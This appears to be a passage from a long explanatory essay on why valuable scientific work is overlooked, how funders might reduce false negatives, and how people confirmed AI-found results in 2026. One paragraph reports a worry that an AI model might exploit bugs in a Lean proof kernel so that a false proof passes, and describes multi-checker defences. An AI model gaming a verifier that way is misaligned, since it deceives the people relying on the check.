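The division changes nothing here, so *B* is 2.5 + 5 + 6.5 = 14. If the paper had 5 citations in year 3 instead of 1, the shortfall that year would be 2.5, or 0.5 after division by 5, and *B* would fall to 8. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores 0, and one that is cited heavily early on can score below 0.

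Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for about 22.4 million papers in the natural and social sciences with at least one citation. They found that delays in recognition ranged continuously from slight to extreme, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that sleeping beauties are not exceptional.

This doesn't contradict Glänzel and Garfield, because extreme delay can be one end of a continuous range and still be rare. Only 1 per cent of the papers had a *B* of 33.21 or more. A paper with no citations for eight years and ten in the ninth would score 35. The other 99 per cent scored below 33.21 because they had less delay or too few later citations.

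The highest scores went to very old papers. Citations of Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption and Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis both began to rise sharply in 2002. That date is a misleading guide to when scientists saw the value of the ideas. Statisticians used principal component analysis widely long before 2002, often without citing Pearson. The number of papers published each year has also grown enormously, which shifts the peak in an old paper's citations towards the present.

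### Papers that open new questions

*Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (Kedrick, Yang and colleagues, 2025) links slow citation to one kind of originality, opening new questions. The researchers analysed about 34 million papers published between 1900 and 2020 and built networks of research topics, in which two topics are linked when a paper first combines them. Occasionally a new link closes a ring of topics and leaves the middle empty. The researchers treat this as a sign that the paper has opened a new question.

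In 1994, for example, Leonard Adleman used DNA molecules to solve a mathematical problem about finding a route through a set of points. Earlier papers had linked computational work on DNA to such route problems only indirectly, through DNA sequencing, image processing and circuit theory. Adleman linked the two directly, which completed a ring of five topics. In 1997, another paper partly filled the middle of the ring by using DNA to simulate circuits.

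Only 0.84 per cent of papers opened a gap of this kind. Compared with papers that combined no new topics, these papers received 6.1 per cent fewer citations in the first five years but 31.4 per cent more over twenty, moving ahead after about eight years. The pattern was weaker for papers that combined new topics without opening a gap, which received 1.9 per cent fewer citations at five years and 6 per cent more at twenty.

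Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan reported that novel papers are slow to gain citations. According to Kedrick and colleagues' summary of this research, work that combines existing knowledge in unusual ways often receives fewer citations at first because other researchers take time to follow the directions it opens.

An early shortfall of 6 per cent is too small to count as neglect. Sumio Iijima's 1991 report on carbon nanotubes, which opened a gap, still received 602 citations within five years. The study also can't establish that opening a gap causes the later success. Gap-opening papers tend to link young topics that then become more popular, and a paper on a growing topic would gain citations anyway. Even so, a university that judged its researchers on five years of citations would slightly underrate the kind of paper that does best over twenty years.

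### Why papers wait

Some papers are recognised only after a related technique becomes practical. In 1951 Thomas Anderson described a way to preserve the three-dimensional structure of specimens for the electron microscope. Garfield reports that other microscopists knew about it, because Anderson had shown them beautiful pictures at meetings, but they seldom used it until scanning electron microscopes became practical in the late 1960s. The paper first passed 10 citations a year in its 19th year, and in 1975 it received 142.

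Other papers first reach the wrong audience. In about 80 per cent of the 1,000 papers with the highest beauty coefficients, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of conflict in a small group, a leading example from the social sciences, received little attention for about 30 years. It became important when network researchers started using his data to test their methods. The anthropologists who had passed over it were not necessarily wrong to do so, since it may have been of little use to them.

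An author's low standing can also slow recognition, as Cole found, but high standing and good connections don't always prevent delay. Albert Einstein was already world-famous in 1935 when he published a paper with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen arguing that quantum mechanics is incomplete, yet that paper has one of the 15 highest beauty coefficients. After one journal rejected Raymond Ahlquist's 1948 paper on how adrenaline acts on the body, his friendship with an eminent physiologist helped him publish it in another. Ahlquist said that scientists then ignored it for five years because it didn't fit ideas that went back to 1890.

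In other cases scientists had good reason to doubt work that later proved right. Researchers proposed in the 1920s and 1930s that the sex glands produce a hormone, later named inhibin, that acts on the pituitary gland. Some attempts to repeat the early experiments failed, and most of the field lost interest. Direct evidence for the hormone accumulated only from about 1965.

### Karikó and Weissman

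Several of these causes together delayed recognition of Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist whose work made the main Covid vaccines possible. She studied messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins. If doctors could put the right mRNA into a patient's cells, the cells could make a protein the patient lacks, or a piece of a virus that trains the immune system.

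Others besides Karikó saw this possibility. *Discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications* (2023), the background paper for her Nobel Prize, dates the first proposals to more than 30 years earlier. According to Rockefeller University's *Katalin Karikó*, other researchers had already used injected mRNA to produce foreign proteins in rodents. Most scientists then lost enthusiasm because mRNA breaks down easily and every material for packaging it had drawbacks.

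Karikó joined the University of Pennsylvania in 1989 and repeatedly applied for grants without success. Funding panels keep their discussions mostly confidential, so accounts of their reasons are partly guesswork. Salon (2021) reports that potential backers found her ideas too novel or thought the body would stop mRNA vaccines from working. Rockefeller University suggests that reviewers may have doubted whether a basic scientist in a clinical department could succeed at something that large, experienced mRNA groups had not dared to try. Bart Anderson, who worked with her as a doctoral student, told Times Higher Education (*How academia shunned the science behind the Covid vaccine*, 2021) that her science was superb but that she lacked influential connections and was no saleswoman.

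In 1995 the University of Pennsylvania demoted Katalin Karikó. She had reached the time limit on her post without winning promotion, and her superiors thought her mRNA work was unproductive, according to Times Higher Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel*.

Two years later she met Drew Weissman, an immunologist who wanted to make an HIV vaccine. When they put her mRNA into immune cells in a dish, the cells made plenty of the HIV protein but also released strong inflammatory signals, which made the mRNA unsafe as a treatment. The sceptics of the early 1990s had been right that mRNA was not ready for patients, even if few of them knew about this problem. But they may still have been wrong to refuse the money, because research grants exist to solve such problems.

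Karikó and Weissman noticed that one type of RNA did not cause inflammation, and that it contained many slightly altered building blocks. When they replaced uridine, one of the four building blocks of mRNA, with an altered form called pseudouridine, most of the inflammation disappeared. *Nature* rejected their paper without review as an "incremental contribution", according to a report quoted by The Philadelphia Citizen. *Immunity* published it in 2005.

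The two scientists expected invitations to conferences, but none came. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reports that for a long time other papers cited the work only a few times a year. Harvey Friedman, who directed the university's infectious diseases division, remembers asking Weissman why the work wasn't in a leading journal. Weissman replied that no one believed the data.

In 2008 they reported that cells also made more protein from the modified mRNA, and that both advantages appeared in mice. Karikó asked for her old position back the following year and, by her account, was told she was "not faculty quality". This decision is harder to defend than the early grant rejections, because by then she had solved a central problem and had results in animals.

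Other biologists took notice in 2010, when Derrick Rossi, then at Harvard, used modified mRNA to turn mature cells into something like embryonic stem cells. His paper attracted wide attention and helped to launch the company Moderna. In 2012 Karikó and Weissman's team reported removing contaminants that caused the remaining inflammation. They also reported that mice given mRNA for a blood-forming hormone made more red blood cells. Karikó moved to the German company BioNTech in 2013. She and Weissman then tested packaging materials from many laboratories and used tiny fat particles to make a vaccine that protected mice and monkeys against the Zika virus.

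BioNTech and Moderna could therefore make vaccines very quickly when Covid arrived in 2020. The Nobel Assembly (2023) called the two laureates' discoveries critical to those vaccines. Earlier funding might have made the technology available sooner, but nobody can say how much sooner, because it also needed packaging that other laboratories were still developing.

### What a history of rejection is worth

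Karikó told Salon that she hopes her example will help young people to "wear rejection as a badge". This is good encouragement for a scientist with a promising idea, but a novice who treats rejection as a sign of merit will usually be wrong.

Rejection counts in favour of an idea only if reviewers reject correct ideas at a higher rate than wrong ones. Suppose scientists propose 1,000 unorthodox ideas, of which 10 are correct, and reviewers reject 8 of the correct ones and 970 of the wrong ones. Although the reviewers miss most of the correct ideas, a rejected idea has only an 8 in 978 chance of being correct, or about 0.8 per cent, slightly less than the 1 per cent chance it had before review. Even if they had rejected all 10 correct ideas and only 900 of the wrong ones, the chance would be only 1.1 per cent.

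Decades later, people write books about the eight and forget the 970. Someone who knows only the famous cases will then think rejected outsiders are often right. Some leaders in Karikó's former departments made a related point when they warned Times Higher Education against judging the past with hindsight, though they had an interest in saying so.

*Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a sleeping beauty. Van Raan told Pesquisa FAPESP that most unnoticed papers stay unnoticed "simply because they are not interesting". The one-in-1,000 figure must miss some good work that no one has yet rediscovered. But rejection or neglect would be a promising sign only if such work were far more common than the work scientists eventually rediscover.

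A neglected mistake can look just like a neglected discovery at the time. In 1972 Stent described experiments in which psychologists claimed to have transferred a memory from a trained animal to an untrained one by injecting an extract of the trained animal's tissue. If true, this would have been enormously important, but few neurophysiologists checked it because they could not connect it to anything they knew about the brain. Stent called the theory premature "whether true or false", a description that would also have fitted Avery's work in 1944.

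Later experiments are more informative than the neglect. Other scientists struggled to repeat the memory experiments, and the claims were never accepted. Rossi, by contrast, used Karikó and Weissman's modified mRNA for his own purpose and found that it worked.

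## Which arrangements help institutions choose better?

Karikó kept working without the grants she applied for, but many scientists in her position would have had to stop. Some funders have tried to make this less common by changing how they award grants.

If a funder makes a fixed number of grants, it can reduce false negatives only by choosing more accurately. Each extra good proposal it accepts replaces a bad one, so false positives fall by the same number. With more money, it can also reduce false negatives by funding more proposals, but it will then accept more bad ones too.

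### Waiting longer before judging

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but unanimously opposed the third, a plan to target specific genes in mammalian cells, because they thought the new DNA would almost never find its matching sequence. The NIH funded him but strongly recommended that he drop the third project. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. Four years later he had strong evidence that gene targeting could work, and the review of his renewal application began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

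*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses this story to illustrate a weakness of short grants. Capecchi believed he would have lost his funding without good results in time, so a more cautious scientist would have taken the reviewers' advice. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) found that, on all four of its measures of risk, the NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, and that the penalty was larger for new investigators.

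The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US non-profit organisation, funds "people, not projects". It typically appoints scientists for five years, renews most of them at least once and lets them change direction when an idea fails. Scientists who lose their appointment receive funding for two more years. HHMI puts off much of its judgement until scientists have produced results. Its first review is lenient, and about 15 per cent of the scientists in one study lost their appointment at that point, compared with 28 per cent of the remainder at the second review. Publishing more made renewal more likely at the second review but not at the first.

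Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 early-career prize winners in the same fields, who depended on outside grants, especially from the NIH. Elite juries had chosen both groups for their promise, but the HHMI scientists already averaged 8.5 papers among the most-cited 1 per cent, against 3.7 for the prize winners.

The researchers therefore estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from earlier papers, NIH funding, sex, type of laboratory and other characteristics. They dropped 49 people who had no good counterpart in the other group, gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

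| Papers | Estimated effect of an HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Most-cited 25% | +31% |
| Most-cited 5% | +55% |
| Most-cited 1% | +97% |

HHMI scientists also published about 35 per cent more papers that did worse than their own least successful earlier paper, and 35 to 43 per cent more that did better than their earlier best. This suggests that they took bigger risks. The additional failures are hard to explain if HHMI merely picked people who were about to succeed anyway. The output of HHMI scientists and the comparison group diverged only four or five years after the appointments, so a review after three years would have found no benefit.

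The comparison can't separate the effect of patience from the effect of HHMI's larger budgets. HHMI scientists published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. The HHMI jury may also have recognised people who were about to become more adventurous. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to less exceptional scientists, and that HHMI's detailed feedback takes up a lot of elite reviewers' time.

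### Drawing lots near the cut-off

Proposals just above and just below a funding line often differ by less than the usual disagreement between reviewers. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian study of 620 funded grants, which estimated that 59 per cent would sometimes have missed out with other reviewers. Wang also cites a study of 165 stimulus projects from the NIH's heart and lung institute, whose citation impact per dollar was not clearly different from that of 458 projects above the usual line.

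If reviewers can't tell which of two proposals is better, choosing by lot loses nothing and saves the time they would spend arguing. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) describes the usual design, a *partial lottery*, in which the funder accepts the best proposals, rejects the worst and draws lots among the rest. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) proposes using a statistical model to estimate how uncertain each proposal's rank is, which helps limit how many proposals enter the draw.

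Other funders draw lots among all proposals that meet a minimum standard. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that this can reject a proposal while funding one that is clearly weaker. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used such a draw for small research grants since 2022. About 60 per cent of applicants pass the quality check, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The Academy reports that 19 per cent of applications succeeded in the 2025–26 round. If 60 per cent passed the check in that round too, each of those had about a 32 per cent chance in the draw, so even the best proposal was likely to be rejected. That may be acceptable for grants of up to £10,000, but it would be a serious drawback for a funder looking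 for breakthroughs.

Applications to the British Academy rose by about 70 per cent after the lottery began. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13 to 19 per cent, and their share of awards rose from 11 to 17 per cent. Since both shares rose by six points, the main change seems to have been in who applied. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know what research the grants have produced.

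Lotteries may also save applicants less work than their supporters hope. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) argues that when few proposals can win, the effort spent on applying comes close to the value of the research. A lottery should reduce this waste because applicants only need to qualify for the draw. But in a New Zealand survey cited in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026), 75 per cent of applicants said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their application. If the British Academy's applicants are similar, 1,100 of them will do nearly twice as much work in total as 600 did.

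Vingre and colleagues evaluated a scheme for risky research run by the Austrian Science Fund (FWF), which had funded 107 of 1,135 anonymous applications by 2025. A jury funds some proposals outright and enters others in a lottery. The funded projects' citations varied more than those of the FWF's standard projects but were no higher on average. This fits a scheme that takes risks, but the lottery may not be the cause, because citations varied almost as much among the scheme's unsuccessful applicants (standard deviation 2.97) as among its successful ones (3.01). The figure for standard projects was 2.45.

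Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* also reports that under the lottery, applicants with more novel past work were more likely to win and a strong citation record mattered less. A fair draw gives everyone in it the same chance, so if the winners had more novel records than the losers, that was luck. A lottery can stop a jury from favouring conventional proposals within the pool, but this jury doesn't seem to have been very cautious. Of the applicants it funded outright, 57 per cent strongly agreed that their idea was risky, compared with 46 per cent of those in the draw and 40 per cent of those it rejected, though only 69 people in the first two groups answered.

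The Novo Nordisk Foundation (NNF) in Denmark planned a more direct test for 2022 to 2024. Panels would sort applications into fundable, unfundable and "grey zone" groups, and would also make an ordinary yes-or-no decision on each one (NNF, 2022). A draw would then choose among the grey-zone applications, so that the foundation could compare the projects each method selected.

### Letting one enthusiast decide

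Averaging reviewers' scores can lead a funder to reject a proposal that one reviewer loves and the others dislike. Suppose four reviewers score four proposals from 1 to 10, and the funder can afford only two proposals.

| Proposal | Scores | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7 |
| Modest | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Divisive | 10, 5, 4, 3 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Flawed | 9, 3, 2, 2 | 4.0 | 9 |

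A funder that chooses by average score will pick Steady and Modest, which nobody objects to. Under a *champion rule*, which lets one enthusiastic reviewer get a proposal funded, Divisive and Flawed could win instead. Averaging favours safe projects because any serious risk gives some reviewers a reason to mark a proposal down, and a reviewer who expects something extraordinary can't give more than 10 to offset this.

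Whether the champion rule is better depends on what the enthusiast knows. If each score is the proposal's true quality plus an independent error, the average of four scores has half the typical error of a single score, while the highest score is probably too generous because it has the largest upward error. But if Divisive's enthusiast is the only reviewer who understands the idea, averaging gives the most useful opinion on the panel only a quarter of the weight.

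The Danish Villum Foundation has used a champion rule since 2017. Each panel member has one "decisive vote", according to the foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025*. Three panel members rate each anonymous application, and according to its *Villum Experiment selection process*, the foundation tries to fund every application that receives a decisive vote. The US National Science Foundation's 2027 budget request proposes trials of a similar rule, the "golden ticket". But Wang reports that the published study of the Danish scheme examined how grantees perceived risk, so it can't show whether the votes picked better research.

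Wang tested the reasoning behind the rule on 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024 by the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine learning conference. The reviewers' scores are public, and Wang found later citations for about 70 per cent of the papers. Wang ranked each year's rejected papers by several rules and, under each rule, selected enough top-ranked papers to enlarge the conference by 10 per cent. The table compares the selected papers' citations over about two years with those of papers drawn at random from the same pool.

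| Rule | Gain over a lottery, in citation percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One unusually strong supporter | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The last rule uses the gap between the top two scores, minus the gap that the average score and the number of reviewers would predict. The highest score alone apparently did well because papers with one high score tend to have high averages too, and its advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average. Wang also paired papers with the same average so that only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who scored it high enough for acceptance. In the 698 pairs with known citations, the difference was only 0.17 percentile points.

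These results are evidence against the idea that a lone high score contains hidden information about a paper's later influence. However, nobody in the study used a real golden ticket. A reviewer who has one vote for a whole round may save it for a proposal they have special reasons to believe in, and scores can't reveal those reasons. Also, Wang measured average citations, whereas champion rules are meant to find rare successes.

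ARPA-E, a US agency that funds energy technology, gives its programme directors even more discretion. Wang cites a study which found that the directors tended to choose proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative, with no significant loss in short-term performance. This is somewhat encouraging for champions, but the study didn't compare the directors' choices with what the same money would have funded under another rule.

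### Paying for a result

A funder can avoid predicting success by offering a prize. The British Longitude Act of 1714 set a prize of up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. Sailors could find the local time from the sun. Because the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, they could have worked out how far east or west they had gone by comparing local time with a clock that still showed the time at their home port.

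To win the full amount, a method had to be accurate to within half a degree on a voyage from Britain to the West Indies. A method accurate to within two-thirds of a degree would earn £15,000, and one accurate to within a degree would earn £10,000. Half a degree corresponds to two minutes of time, so on a six-week voyage a clock could gain or lose no more than about 3 seconds a day.

John Harrison, a self-taught clockmaker, spent decades building three large sea clocks and then a watch, now called H4. On a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62, H4 was about 5 seconds out after 81 days, once Harrison's son had corrected for its known daily drift. The Board of Longitude, which judged the entries, objected that nobody knew Jamaica's longitude well enough to check the result, and that one success might be luck. On a second voyage, to Barbados in 1764, the error was about 39 seconds, or 10 nautical miles,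 a third of the error the top prize allowed.

The Board still didn't pay the full prize, because the Act also said that a method must prove "practicable and useful at sea", and the Board doubted that a single watch met this condition. In 1765 Parliament offered Harrison half the money if he explained how the watch worked, and the other half once other people could make watches like it. Harrison thought this changed the rules. He also distrusted Nevil Maskelyne, an astronomer who favoured a rival method based on the position of the Moon. Maskelyne had helped measure the longitude of Barbados for the trial, and in 1765 he became Astronomer Royal, which gave him a seat on the Board. Harrison received the first half that year. In 1773, when he was 80, Parliament granted him a further £8,750 after he appealed to the king.

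The voyages showed how well one watch kept time on two occasions, but not whether other watchmakers could copy it at a reasonable price, which mattered more to a navy with hundreds of ships. The Board had good reason to ask for copies, but the 1714 Act should have specified how many successful trials and copies a winner needed. Leaving that to a board that included supporters of a rival method made a dispute very likely.

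Prizes have a big advantage for judges with little expertise, because a test can show them how well a clock keeps time at sea. A false positive is unlikely if the test is demanding enough. However, competitors must pay for their own work until they win, and John Harrison might not have finished his marine clock without the grants that the Board of Longitude began to give him in 1737. A prize also requires someone to describe the result in advance. A funder could have offered one for an mRNA vaccine in 1990, but hardly anyone would have thought to offer one for replacing the uridine in mRNA.

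### Several funders instead of one

Having several funders protects a scientist from bad luck with any one panel, just as having several journals protects an author. If each of *n* funders independently accepts a proposal with probability *p*, the probability that at least one accepts it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose there are 100 good proposals and 900 bad ones, and each funder accepts 30 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the bad ones. In the last row of the table, the funders have the same tastes and all reject unfashionable proposals, which make up half of the good ones and half of the bad ones. They accept fashionable proposals at twice the original rates, 60 per cent of the good and 10 per cent of the bad, so each funder's overall acceptance rates are unchanged.

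| | Good proposals funded | Bad proposals funded |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 30 | 45 |
| Five independent funders | 83 | 204 |
| Five funders with the same tastes | 49 | 184 |

Five independent funders miss only 17 good proposals, compared with 70 for a single funder, but they fund more than four times as many bad ones and need money for 287 grants instead of 75. If they had to share the single funder's budget, each would have to be stricter, and much of the gain would disappear. If the funders shared tastes, adding more would help very little, because the first five would already have accepted nearly every good proposal that any funder with those tastes would accept.

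Having five funders, any of which can accept a proposal, is much like giving each of five reviewers a champion's vote, with similar strengths and weaknesses. It works best when the funders have different reasons for their decisions, as HHMI and the NIH may. When HHMI scientists applied for NIH grants, NIH reviewers gave them worse scores than they gave the prize winners, although the HHMI scientists produced more highly cited papers. Azoulay and colleagues think the NIH's cautious reviewing may discourage exploration, but they also note that the HHMI scientists may have put less effort into their applications because their funding was secure.

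Some evidence suggests that scientists find money elsewhere when one funder rejects them. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* estimates that winning a standard NIH research grant leads to only about one additional publication over five years, an increase of about 7 per cent. It suggests that the effect is small partly because the market for research funding is competitive. If rejected applicants often get support from other funders, an NIH rejection does less damage than it would if the NIH were the only funder, though applying repeatedly takes time away from research.

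### The case for ordinary review

Most proposals will not lead to important work, so loosening standards even slightly can let in many bad ones. The hypothetical funder in the first section accepted only 10 of its 900 unimportant proposals. If a new rule let in another 5 per cent of those 900, the funder would support 45 more unimportant proposals. To justify that expense, the rule would also have to let in many of the 60 important proposals the funder had rejected.

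Expert panels are reasonably good at screening out weak work. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers could identify poor papers but couldn't rank the good ones, and Wang's results show that reviewers' average scores still contain some information about papers they have rejected. Panels don't have to be large. Wang cites a study of 280 grant applications in which the average score predicted the funder's decision much better than a single reviewer's score did, but having more than four reviewers brought little further benefit.

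The alternatives also rely on expert review. Partial lotteries use it to decide which proposals enter the draw, and HHMI uses it to choose scientists and later to decide whom to renew. Applicants seem to understand the value of expert review. In Vingre and colleagues' survey, 81 per cent of successful and 57 per cent of unsuccessful applicants accepted the lottery for this scheme, but about half of each group thought it increased the risk of funding poor projects.

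Caution helps reviewers keep out bad work, but it can also make them reject promising work. In an experiment with mock reviews, *Peer review* (2022) found that a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did.

### Which changes reduce false negatives at a low cost?

A funder that can afford a few more grants should probably start with the runners-up in its existing ranking. Wang's evidence suggests that they are better than a random selection of rejected applications, so funding them should lead to fewer failures than a lottery would. However, neither this approach nor a champion rule would help a project like Capecchi's third one, because every reviewer opposed it.

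Long appointments with the freedom to change direction can help such projects, and the HHMI study is the best evidence that any of these arrangements produces more breakthroughs. These appointments also lead to more failures, but a later review can limit how long the funder pays for a failing project. A public agency could try them with a small share of its budget before assuming that they work for researchers outside an elite.

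A lottery among proposals that reviewers can't tell apart should leave both kinds of error roughly unchanged, so the reasons to use one are fairness and saved time. If the lottery includes proposals that reviewers can tell apart, both kinds of error will increase.

Funders with different tastes should rescue some work that divides a field, and champion rules might do the same within one institution. Nobody has yet shown that either rescues enough good work to make up for the bad work it lets in. Limiting the number of votes at least limits how many bad projects a champion rule can let in. The Villum Foundation's panel has 21 members with one decisive vote each, so they can push through at most 21 projects in a round.

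## How can people confirm a discovery they could not have made?

Unlike a funder choosing among proposals, someone who judges finished work can sometimes check the result itself. In October and November 2026, people confirmed three results that AI had found, in number theory, cryptography and mathematical physics. Confirming the number theory and cryptography results took a day or two. The physics result took about a month, because experts first had to check that the AI had proved the theorem its makers had announced.

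### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the claim that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong.

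On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. Yet *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the communities of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day.

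### What a proof checker verifies

In an ordinary mathematics paper, an author can skip steps that readers will find obvious. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Each step must follow by a fixed rule from the axioms or from something already proved. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step and rejects the proof if any fails. The check doesn't require understanding why the proof works, and the author's reputation doesn't affect the result.

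Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, adds that even after the kernel accepts a proof, readers must check that it contains no cheats, such as extra axioms, and that the formal statement means what the author claims. Otherwise, someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line.

A computer can also check a proof for extra axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files of the proof compiled and that its main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file, and a second, independently written kernel also found no errors. A log from the day of the release, included in Sutherland's (2026) *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that the second kernel took less than 28 minutes.

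Kernels can have bugs, and people found several in 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that some people worried a model might exploit one instead of finding a valid proof. Breitner had not seen a model do this unless someone asked it to. The usual protection is to run several checkers and hope they don't all have the same bug. As with experts, this fails if they share a mistake. Two of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof therefore came with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

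Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had helped find the proof. This would be a serious weakness if nobody else had looked, but dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file, and Rubinstein published his scripts so that others could repeat his checks.

### Why someone still has to read the statement

A proof checker doesn't check whether a theorem is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of a mathematician who works with Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for any natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and any power *n* of at least 3. The natural numbers in Lean include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

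This slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the conditions accidentally required *n* to be both above 2 and below 2, no number would meet them. The theorem would then be true only because it covered no cases, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of it.

A reader can also misjudge what accompanying code covers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a novice who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

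The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to trust. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it for Mathlib the year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Experts in Lean and in number theory had also vetted it. The Lean and number theory communities then used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

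Other theorems take far more reading. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the difficult definitions. The best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem, since a garbled version would probably be false. That is good evidence, but weaker than having people read the definitions.

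### Seeds from a clock

People could confirm the discovery about the elliptic-curve seeds with much less than a proof checker. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of the internet's traffic, and its users have to agree on which curves to use. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of curves, each with a "seed", a string of letters and digits that a fixed procedure turns into part of the curve's equation. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining their origin. Sceptics could imagine the agency trying seeds until it found a curve that only it could break.

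The best available story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds from a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the wording. In 2023 Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a bounty of $12,288 for the answer and promised to triple it if the winners gave the money to a non-profit, which they did.

Claude and a team at Anthropic found that the story was wrong and that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. The team claimed the bounty on October 15, 2026. Valsorda (2026) wrote his own version of the program to check the answer, and confirmed it the next day in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*.

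A match is convincing because it is so unlikely to happen by luck. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so if the generator produces 1,000 candidate seeds for each second, there are about 63 billion candidates. A seed has 160 bits, which allows about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, so the chance that any candidate matches a given published seed by luck is about 1 in 2 × 10³⁷. Even someone who knows nothing about elliptic curves can run the program and compare its output with the published standard, so the origin of the seeds has become what Goldman would call an exoteric matter.

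People had been looking for a sentence, but they accepted a clock as soon as they saw the match. Scientists who expected a different answer from Avery's or Polanyi's took years to accept their findings because they had no comparably strong test.

The match doesn't by itself prove that the curves are safe. Valsorda found that the procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody has explained why the others are missing. The NSA could also have run the generator at many times and kept the results it liked. But it would have had far fewer curves to choose from by varying the clock time than by inventing sentences, so a hidden weakness is now much less plausible.

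### A theorem that was too weak

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory, which Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills introduced in 1954, to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. They had relied on its quantum version for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. In late October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found such a proof, which would solve half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), OpenAI left outside experts to verify the proof, explain it, trace the earlier work behind it and decide how to publish it.

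The Nobel laureate David Gross chaired the five-member committee. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a statement of November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) described their main task as checking that the definitions and the problem statement matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They relied on Lean to check the steps of the proof.

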